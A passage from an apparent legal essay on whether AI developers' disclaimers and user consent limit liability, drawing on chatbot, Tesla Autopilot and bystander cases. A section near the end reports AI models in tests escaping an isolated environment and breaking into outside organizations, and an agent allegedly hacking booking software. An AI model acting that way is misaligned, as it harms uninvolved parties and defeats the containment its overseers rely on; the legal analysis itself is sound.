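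Walters had never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the company could not have used them as a waiver against him. But it didn't need a waiver, because defamation depends partly on how readers understand the words, and a warning can change that understanding no matter whom the words are about. Similarly, a newspaper that labels a story "Satire" doesn't need permission from the politician it mocks.

The decision is narrow. Riehl had the real court papers and good reasons to doubt the summary, and other courts don't have to follow a Georgia trial judge. The court asked what a reasonable reader would believe, but in the experiments on medical students and sunscreen, general warnings had little measurable effect on what actual readers believed. If an employer believed a false accusation and fired the person it named, that person would suffer real harm, and a similar warning would be much less persuasive.

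In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian case about the bereavement fare, the customer did believe the chatbot. Its wrong answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have found it there. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada also tried to rely on its conditions of carriage but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

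The airline would have had a better argument if it had put a notice beside the chatbot saying that its answers might be wrong. But it would still have had to explain why it offered customers an information service that it told them not to trust. Ana's developer would face the same question if it advertised help with medicines but disclaimed that help in its terms.

Character.AI goes further than OpenAI by telling users to "treat everything it says as fiction", in a notice archived by ConductAtlas (2026). That might defeat a defamation claim like Walters's. The notice is less convincing when a character contradicts it, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Knowing that something is fiction also doesn't prevent every kind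 of harm. Garcia's case concerned her son's attachment to a character he knew from television, and people can become attached to characters they know aren't real.

### The state lawsuits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that the states sued under their consumer protection laws and accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

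No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect". The stakes may be high. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

A state that sues to enforce its own law has not accepted OpenAI's terms, so the arbitration clause and the $100 cap are unlikely to help the company. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), holding that a worker's arbitration agreement did not prevent a federal agency from suing the employer.

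OpenAI could still use its warnings as evidence that it deceived nobody. But in consumer protection cases, courts generally consider the overall impression a company gives, and an accurate sentence in the terms doesn't usually excuse a misleading advertisement. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, made that kind of accusation when she said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If the states can prove that OpenAI promised more in its public statements than in its terms, the difference could count against the company.

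The attorneys general similarly state in their bankruptcy notice that Character.AI marketed its app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", as Bot Mutiny reports. A company that knew of particular dangers can't easily defend itself by showing that it told users the chats were unpredictable.

Private plaintiffs have started to argue that unpredictability is a defect. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI over the death of Tiru Chabba in a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. Rinkerman reports that the complaint lists "unpredictable failure modes" among the product's hazards and cites OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI could reply that every useful language model sometimes fails unexpectedly. Joshi would then probably need to point to a reasonable alternative design, such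 as one that alerted a human reviewer when a user seemed to be planning an attack.

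## Drivers, manufacturers and automated vehicles

Courts have said little so far about whether a chatbot's terms protect its developer from injury claims, but juries have decided similar cases about cars. Tesla warns drivers that its Autopilot software needs constant supervision, and drivers must accept this warning on the touchscreen before they first use the steering feature. Autopilot also depends on learned behavior, because it uses neural networks trained on images to pick out lanes, signs and other vehicles. Ordinary code did much of the rest at the time of the 2019 crashes that led to these trials.

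### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. Three of them matter here:

- **Level 2.** The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the car's mistakes. Autopilot is a Level 2 system.
- **Level 3.** The car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the car asks.
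- **Level 4.** The car needs nobody to take over, though it may work only in certain areas. Waymo's robotaxis are an example.

The important distinction for responsibility is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver who is warned that the software may make mistakes is expected to watch for them. A robotaxi passenger can act on the same warning only by not taking the ride. Ana is in between, because she can check a dose against the leaflet but can't watch the payments her assistant makes while she is asleep.

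### The California verdicts

Justine Hsu was driving her Tesla through stop-and-go traffic in a Los Angeles suburb when the car, on Autopilot, swerved into the median. The airbag broke her jaw and knocked out several teeth. In April 2023 a jury found that Autopilot had not failed to perform safely and awarded her nothing.

*Exclusive-Tesla's Autopilot never claimed to be self-pilot* (Roy, Levine and Jin, 2023) reports what two of the jurors said afterwards. Olivia Apsher, who led the jury, pointed to the car's audible and visual warnings "indicating that it is your responsibility". Mitchell Vasseur said that Tesla had been adamant that drivers stay alert, and that Hsu would have avoided the accident by paying more attention. Her lawyer replied that the car's warning to put her hands on the wheel came less than a second before it hit the curb. The manual also counted against her, because it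 restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads and she was on a city street (Marquette Law School, *Tesla Wins First Trial Involving “Autopilot,” but More Serious Cases Loom*, 2023).

Vasseur added that anyone could have made Hsu's mistake. He meant this kindly, but under the Third Restatement, manufacturers are expected to design their products to prevent common mistakes where they reasonably can.

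The second trial, in Riverside that October, is weaker evidence about warnings. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway at 65 miles per hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. The crash killed Lee and seriously injured his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on, according to Fortune (2023). The jury sided with Tesla nine to three.

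But according to Carrier Management, the court had asked the jurors only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering. They did not have to decide whether Tesla's warnings were adequate or whether a better design would have kept Lee safe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, thought both verdicts showed that juries still hold the human in the driver's seat responsible. That seems right about Hsu's case. In Lee's case, the injured passengers also lost, though they weren't driving and had accepted no warnings.

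### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's limit of 45 miles per hour and took the car to 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her friend Dillon Angulo, neither of whom had consented to the use of Autopilot.

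In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The jurors put the compensatory damages at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was as follows:

| | Full damages | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | about $129 million | $42.6 million |

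They added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct and deter others from it. Tesla alone had to pay these, so it owed about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant.

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that a driver who sued after the same division of fault would collect nothing in most states, because their version of comparative fault bars recovery by anyone who bears most of the blame. California has no such cutoff, so he would recover a third of his losses there.

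In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. On July 9 business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

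The size of that limit depends on which compensatory figure the court multiplies. If the court triples Tesla's share, the limit would be about $128 million, and the total would fall to roughly $170 million. If it triples the full compensatory damages, the limit would be $387 million, and the $200 million award would stand.

### Why the warnings did not protect Tesla in Miami

In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Bloom refused Tesla's pretrial request to reject the claim that it had failed to warn drivers. The messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not that he might kill someone if he didn't, so under Florida law they were instructions rather than warnings. The manual mentioned serious injury and death, and the judge thought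 its wording appeared clear. McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat a claim about warnings, but the victims' expert testified that drivers had trouble reaching the electronic manual, and a jury could blame Tesla for that.

Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn, because every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Judge Bloom thought the question was instead whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he knew he was responsible for the car, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. So he may not have known the risk, even though he knew his duty. Similarly, a user can accept "sole risk" for a chatbot's answers without knowing what kind of mistake to look for.

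Marketing helped the victims show that this belief was reasonable. Tesla claimed in a 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, had spoken of "superhuman sensors". Tesla (2025) objected in a post-trial motion that McGee had never heard Musk's statements, so they could not have misled him. Judge Bloom had dismissed a separate misrepresentation claim because the victims hadn't relied on anything Tesla said. But under one Florida test, whether a design is defective depends on how safely an ordinary consumer would expect the product to perform. Advertising can shape that expectation even if a particular driver never saw it.

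The victims' expert admitted having no scientific study to show that the name "Autopilot" confuses people, but some evidence suggests that users expect too much. In a survey published in 2022, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that 42 percent of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The figure for General Motors' Super Cruise was 53 percent, so the name "Autopilot" can't be the whole explanation.

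Tesla's records may have hurt it more than its advertising did. When a driver ignored repeated alerts, Autopilot shut itself off, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot back on. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had evidence that its warnings weren't working on McGee, but the car kept letting him restart Autopilot.

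The manual also told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee activate it on a two-lane county road. A manufacturer that knows where its system shouldn't operate can often enforce that limit in software, whether or not the driver has read the manual.

Tesla has serious objections. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash at McGee's speed, that he was steering and accelerating himself for the last 20 seconds, and that the car gave him one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. It also argued that the victims' experts had not identified any comparable car with all three features they wanted: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026)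 supports Tesla, warning that such braking would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there and risk being hit from behind.

That is a good argument against the third feature, but not against the other two. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a camera that monitored the driver's face and a restriction to mapped highways. It is less clear whether either feature would have stopped McGee from reaching for his phone. A driver who knows the car isn't steering itself may be less likely to bend down, but the victims' experts conceded that people without Autopilot also get distracted by phones and run that same stop sign.

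Several differences between the cases may explain why warnings succeeded with one jury and failed with another. Hsu was asking to be paid for an accident she could have prevented. The Miami jurors could blame the driver for most of the crash and still compensate two people who had done nothing wrong. They also had evidence about strikeouts and marketing, and had to judge the design as well as the warnings. Between the California verdicts and the Miami one, the federal road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not adequately keep drivers' attention on the road.

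Part of the $200 million may have little to do with warnings. The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding data from the crash, and one of their experts later told the press that the jury saw the punitive damages as a response to this. Tesla says the judge found no bad faith. The trials differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

The victims' lawyers also asked Judge Bloom to leave open the possibility that mistakes in AI software are manufacturing defects. She refused, because in Florida such a defect arises when something goes wrong in making a particular unit, and the lawyers had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from what Tesla intended. Her ruling supports treating most learned behavior as a matter of design. It also rules out, at least in Florida, the argument that a fault in every copy of a model can be a manufacturing defect.

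### How well people supervise automation

A Level 2 warning works only if drivers can do what it tells them. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Seventy-six people drove on a test track for about half an hour in cars with highly reliable automation. At the end, the car failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a dummy car or a garbage bag. Although reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, 21 of them (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

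Some of these drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, but still crashed. The drivers had just watched the car handle everything correctly, and many apparently expected it to keep doing so. People who get used to a reliable system can learn to disregard an accurate warning, which is a problem for a developer that warns users only once, at sign-up.

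Drivers on public roads pay less attention as they get used to automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for about a month, some of them in a Volvo that could keep itself centered in its lane. By the end, those drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as when they started, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The sample was small, but the researchers observed ordinary driving.

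In a later study by the institute, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. Most of the time they cleared the warning within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, which shows that a hand is on the wheel but not that the driver is watching the road.

So a driver who accepts Tesla's terms promises something that many people can't reliably do for long. This should reduce the blame for a driver whose attention drifts after an hour on an empty highway. It should reduce McGee's blame much less, because he chose to reach for his phone at 62 miles per hour, which most people can avoid doing.

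### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when automation fails, the blame can fall on a human supervisor who had only limited control. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the supervisor protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, although years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

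Something similar may have happened after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety operator, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, supports Elish's idea experimentally. Participants read about cars in which a person and a machine shared control and the car killed a pedestrian. In some stories, the main driver was doing the right thing until the other one wrongly overrode it. Participants put more blame on the one that made the mistake, whether it was the human or the machine. In other stories, the main driver made a mistake and the other failed to step in, so both were at fault. Participants then blamed the machine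 less than the human.

In most Level 2 crashes, as in the second kind of story, both the software and the driver miss something. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars. The 67 to 33 split in Miami fits this pattern, though McGee's conduct was bad enough to explain it without any bias. The experiments also left out much of what real jurors hear, such as a company's records of earlier misuse. Those records may make the user seem less of a cause, as the skipped tests did in Carro and Lagnado's experiment.

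### Laws that ask who was driving

Lawmakers have started to settle some of these disputes in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. While an authorized self-driving feature is on, she can't be guilty of an offense for how the car drives. If it runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorization must answer to the regulator. She keeps the duties that don't involve driving, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. She must also take over when the car issues a valid request, and she loses her immunity if she doesn't do so in time.

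When the government decides whether to authorize a car, it must apply safety principles meant to ensure that the car is at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and exhausted people. The Act also makes it an offense to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, so marketing like that disputed in Miami could be dealt with before anyone was hurt. Much of this is not yet in force, but in 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

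An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people, including the user, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can reduce its liability to a user who made unauthorized changes to the software or neglected a safety-critical update, but it can't exclude liability just because she accepted that the car was unpredictable. A user can also lose her claim if the accident happened wholly because she carelessly let the car drive itself when it shouldn't have.

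Under German law, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even without fault when the vehicle injures someone in operation. Compulsory insurance covers this liability. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she wasn't at fault. Since 2017 she has been allowed to turn her attention away from the road while an approved automated system drives, as long as she stays ready to take over when the system prompts her or when it is obvious that she should. If she used the system as intended, she can generally show that she wasn't at fault. A 2021 law allowed driverless cars in approved areas, with a technical supervisor overseeing them remotely.

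The keeper's strict liability doesn't cover someone injured while driving the car. A German driver whose automated car steers into a wall therefore has to claim on her own accident insurance or sue the manufacturer, while a British user in the same position can claim from the car's insurer.

The readiness that both countries require can be hard to achieve. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 60 meters in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. A law that holds the user responsible as soon as the car asks for help would again blame her for crashes she may not have had time to prevent, so how long the car must wait after asking matters a great deal.

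Texas law is narrower. Under a 2017 statute, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the operator while the system is engaged, but only for deciding whether the car has obeyed traffic laws. Ordinary tort and product law still determine who pays for injuries. In California, police previously had nobody to ticket when a car with no driver broke a traffic law. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.

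None of these rules depends on whether the car's behavior was learned. A careful and competent driver stops at a red light, so a car that doesn't stop has failed the test, whether the cause was a bad line of code or a neural network that misread the light. Engineers need to know the cause to fix the fault, but the injured person and the insurer that pays her don't. Because the rules apply to how the car drove, they also leave no room for the argument that nobody could have predicted the particular mistake.

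This works partly because people already agree on what good driving looks like. It also applies only to cars that count as self-driving. The British Act gives no immunity to the driver of a Level 2 car, however well the car usually drives, so a system's classification can matter more than anything the driver reads on its screen.

### Geistfeld's disclosed crash risk

Mark Geistfeld, an American law professor, has made perhaps the best case for letting disclosure limit a manufacturer's liability. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), he considers cars that need no human driver. Since every car in a fleet runs the same software, he treats the fleet as having a single driver, whose record anyone can measure. On his proposal, the manufacturer meets its duty for the risk that remains if it does two things:

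1. It shows through testing that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.
2. It discloses the remaining risk of a crash to buyers, through the yearly cost of insuring the car.

If the car then crashes while working as designed, the manufacturer isn't liable. It would still be strictly liable if the crash came from a malfunction, such as a programming bug that made the system freeze. Geistfeld wanted federal regulators to adopt these requirements so that manufacturers would not face different rules in every state.

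A buyer learns much more from an insurance premium than from the warning "may be unpredictable". If the same cover costs $900 a year for one car and $1,500 for another, she can compare them before she buys without knowing anything about neural networks. The insurer also loses money if it sets the premium too low, so it has a reason to estimate the risk properly. Stein cites Kyle Colonna's objection that people should not be held to assume the risks of autonomous cars, because consumers have no power over how well companies design them. A visible premium partly answers this by letting buyers choose the safer car.

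A premium measures the risk imperfectly, though. It also covers theft and repairs, so a car that injures half as many people could cost just as much to insure if its sensors are expensive to replace. And a buyer can't tell from a $900 premium what kind of crash to expect or, for example, whether the car has trouble with snow.

Averages can also hide who is at risk. Imagine that, over the same distance, conventional cars injure 80 of their own occupants and 20 cyclists, while an automated fleet injures 20 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total injuries fall by half, from 100 to 50, but injuries to cyclists rise by 50 percent. Cyclists don't see the premium either. A separate standard for each group would solve part of this problem but would require more testing.

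Testing automated vehicles enough to show that they are safe is already difficult. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Those drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is $-\ln(0.05)/(1.09\times10^{-8})$. Showing that the fleet was twice as safe would take 550 million miles, and the testing might have to start again after a major software update.

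Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure its injury rate sooner. In a 2025 study, researchers at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. But they drove these miles on public roads, when Waymo was already carrying passengers. A company would find it very hard to meet a rule that required the same evidence before release, and a simulator can only test situations that someone thought to include.

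Geistfeld's distinction between a malfunction and a fully functioning system is also hard to apply to learned behavior. If a network fails to recognize an overturned truck because its training data included few of them, the software has run as designed but produced the wrong answer. On his account, this looks like part of the disclosed risk, and the manufacturer wouldn't pay. An injured passenger might reply that the company could have added a thousand pictures of overturned trucks at little cost. American design-defect law would normally let her make that argument, whereas a single standard for the whole fleet tends to exclude it.

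The buyer's agreement matters very little in this proposal. She doesn't have to tick a box or give up a right, and the premium would not protect a manufacturer whose fleet had failed the safety test. Disclosure comes after someone has shown that the product is safe enough to sell.

The developer of Ana's assistant would find it hard to copy. Cars have one main task, and more than a century of accidents provides a human standard for it. An assistant answers medical questions, pays bills and writes to the neighbors, and no single figure covers all of these tasks. The developer could start with one function: compare the assistant's errors on doses with those of pharmacists, and find an insurer willing to cover the difference. If no insurer would quote a price, that would also be worth disclosing.

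## People who never agreed

The buyer of an automated car can learn something about its risk from the insurance premium, but a cyclist on the same road never sees the premium. Ben is in the cyclist's position, and Ana consented only for herself when she ticked the box.

### Bystanders

Bystanders are people a system harms even though they never used it or agreed to anything. Stein considers bystanders the weakest case for the assumption of risk defense, because people don't consent to a risk merely by being out in the world. In 1879, a Vermont court held that people who hadn't meant to watch a fireworks display did not assume the risk of injury from it.

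An Illinois appeals court explained the reasoning in 1978, in the case of James Barr, a road worker who lost a leg below the knee. He was standing 15 to 20 feet in front of an asphalt spreader, looking the other way, when a road grader pushed it into him at about one mile an hour and a wheel ran over his leg. The court said that someone who knows a product is dangerous can stop using it, and loses the law's protection if he continues. A bystander doesn't have that control, and the judges found it "difficult to visualize" a case in which the defense would apply to one.

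Barr still lost, because the majority thought that the unguarded wheel had not caused the accident and that the manufacturer could not have foreseen that the grader's driver would fail to look ahead for ten seconds or more. So a bystander may defeat the consent defense and still fail to prove his claim. Justice Barry, dissenting in *Barr v. Rivinius, Inc*, argued that Illinois law allowed a jury to hold the manufacturer strictly liable.

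The defense occasionally works against bystanders. One night in 1966, Scott Baker jogged across a street in California in front of a Dodge with its headlights on. He sued Chrysler, arguing that the metal molding around the headlight had made his injuries worse, and lost. In *Baker v. Chrysler Corp* (1976), Christian wrote for the appeals court that "even bystanders" can assume a risk. The jury could find that Baker saw the car coming and unreasonably ran in front of it, and the defense didn't require him to know about the molding.

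This exception depends on what the bystander saw and did, not on any agreement between the driver and Chrysler. It might well apply to Ben if he saw a delivery robot rolling toward him and jumped in front of it as a joke, but he can't see Ana's assistant writing a message about him.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber settled with her family within two weeks, so no court decided whether she had assumed any risk. Stein thinks an assumption-of-risk defense would have failed. Uber could still have argued comparative fault because she was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, but that argument doesn't involve consent.

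In one respect, product law protects bystanders more than buyers. The Supreme Court of California extended strict liability to bystanders in 1969, calling injuries to them "a perfectly foreseeable risk of the maker's enterprise", as a later California court recalled in *Shepard v. Superior Court*. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, *Elmore v. American Motors Corp*, the court thought bystanders needed more protection because they can't inspect the product or choose a reputable manufacturer. By that reasoning, Ben's case is stronger because he never agreed to anything.

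Ben may still have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Another law professor, Anat Lior, adds that courts can sometimes infer fault without knowing how a model works, for example just from the fact that an automated car ran a red light.

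Axios also describes a case much like Ben's. An Australian asked his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and gave him another customer's place. On Lior's reasoning, that customer wouldn't need an expert on neural networks to show that something had gone wrong, but would still have to show that the user, the developer or the company that set up the agent had been careless.

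### Organizations that AI models broke into

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models had also used accounts on four other services. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered three organizations' systems without permission during tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and notified everyone affected.

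None of these organizations had accepted terms that covered the tests. Some of their employees may have had ChatGPT or Claude accounts, but people who sign up for a chatbot don't agree to let its developer's models into their employer's computers. No customer was to blame either, because the developers had chosen to run the tests. Both companies had switched off some of the safeguards they use on released models. They had a good reason, since they wanted to measure what the models could do, but this made them depend more on the isolation of the test environment.

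Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been told they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It looked for the cause in their training and could not find a single one. Anthropic neither wanted nor fully understood this learned behavior, yet it had already said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That promise covers repairs, not compensation, but it is much closer to Kiener's idea of taking responsibility than a line in the terms of use is.

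On September 29 an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face intrusion. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). It wants a court order against similar conduct and says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident. OpenAI called the suit without merit, Constantin reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

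California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and the company replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Even if that is true, a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held that tugboat owners should have carried radios, even though hardly any did. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) sees a plausible case of recklessness under the federal computer fraud statute when a company disables a capable model's safeguards and tests it in an environment connected to outside networks.

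### Passing the cost to Ana

Ana's agreement can't remove Ben's claim. But if a court orders the developer to pay him $30,000, an indemnity like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms could require Ana to reimburse the developer. Indemnities often cover legal fees too, so if the developer spent $80,000 on lawyers and won, Ana could owe that $80,000.

This can be fair when Ana caused the harm deliberately. If she told the assistant to spread a lie that Ben had robbed his employer, she should pay. But the developer hardly needs an indemnity for that, because American courts often let one defendant recover from another who shares the blame. The clause makes the most difference when Ana did nothing wrong. Suppose she asked the assistant to write to the city about Ben's fence, and it invented a criminal record for him and sent the letter before she could read it. Under an indemnity, she would have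 to cover the developer's liability for a product she can neither inspect nor retrain.

In the United States, courts usually read an indemnity as covering a company's own negligence only if the wording is clear. In Britain, such a term binds a consumer only if it is fair.

An indemnity is also worth no more than Ana can pay. If she has $5,000, the developer bears the other $25,000. Ben still gets his money as long as the developer is solvent, because his claim doesn't depend on her promise. If the developer is bankrupt, her promise doesn't help him much, because she made it to the developer.

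The developer could instead spread the cost across all its users. If 100 people like Ben each won $30,000 in a year, a developer with a million users could cover the awards by charging each user $3. Under an indemnity, the developer could demand $30,000 from each of 100 users who had behaved no worse than the rest. An indemnity is easier to defend when the customer is a business that has lawyers, carries insurance and can bargain over the clause.

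In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors about uncertain liability and contract protections if its agents cause harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

### Children and their parents

In most American states, a minor can cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, with exceptions for necessities such as food. Cancelling can also void the waiver, the damages cap and the arbitration clause. But some courts have refused to let teenagers cancel a website's terms while continuing to use it. In 2022 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an arbitrator had to decide whether a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11 could escape its arbitration clause because of her age. The parents suing over Character.AI faced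 the same difficulty.

If a child cancels the contract, the developer can still argue that the child knew the risk or was careless. Both arguments are hard to win, because a 13-year-old's click is very poor evidence that he understood what a chatbot might do to him, and courts generally judge a child's conduct by the standard of other children the same age, not an adult's.

OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but that permission doesn't waive the child's legal claims. A parent who signs a waiver accepts a risk that falls on the child, and states disagree about whether a parent can give up a child's claim before an injury happens. Stein cites a Florida appeals court that refused in 2008 to enforce such a waiver for a water-skiing company. Courts in Ohio and California have upheld some parental waivers for sports and recreation. The Ohio case involved a nonprofit soccer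 club, and the judges worried that volunteers would stop running such clubs if parents could sue them. That concern hardly applies to a company with millions of users.

### Employees

An employee may use an assistant only because her manager told her to. Her employer accepted the terms but ordinarily can't give up her claim against the developer for her own injuries.

Suppose the assistant tells a cleaner to mix two chemicals that produce a poisonous gas. Workers' compensation pays her a limited amount regardless of fault, and in exchange she usually can't sue her employer. She can still sue the developer. The developer may argue that she assumed the risk, but some courts doubt that employees choose such risks freely.

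One employer tried to treat the job itself as consent. A worker in Illinois complained that her company had unlawfully collected her fingerprint to record her hours. The company replied that any risk to her privacy was inherent in her employment, which she had chosen. A federal court rejected this argument in 2020. If it had succeeded, an employer could have treated almost any new tool as something its workers had agreed to.

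When an employee relies on the assistant in her work and her mistake harms someone else, her employer is normally liable. That seems right, since the employer chose the tool and decided how much time she had to check it.

### Professionals who pass on a risk

A professional who chooses a tool for her own work can much more plausibly take over some of the developer's responsibility. A radiologist, for example, is trained and insured. She can compare a tool's readings with her own and refuse to use it if it does badly.

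American law already has a similar rule for prescription drugs. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The patient can get the drug only through the doctor, who knows her history and can weigh the risks for her. The doctor must then tell the patient what she needs to know to decide.

The rule concerns only warnings, so a patient can still sue the maker over a contaminated batch. It also protects the maker only if the warning to the doctor was adequate. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. A Vermont jury found the drug's warnings inadequate, and the US Supreme Court upheld her award of more than $6 million in 2009.

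Courts have also made exceptions where no doctor considers the individual patient, as in some mass vaccination programs. An AI system that reads 10,000 scans overnight and writes to the patients itself would be closer to a vaccination program than to a prescription.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a much broader protection for AI developers in June 2025. Her bill, S. 2081, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" used the product to serve a client. The term covers licensed people, such as doctors and lawyers, who are bound by professional standards and exercise independent judgment.

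To qualify, the developer would have to do the following:

- Before release, publish a model card, a technical document describing the training data sources, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards.
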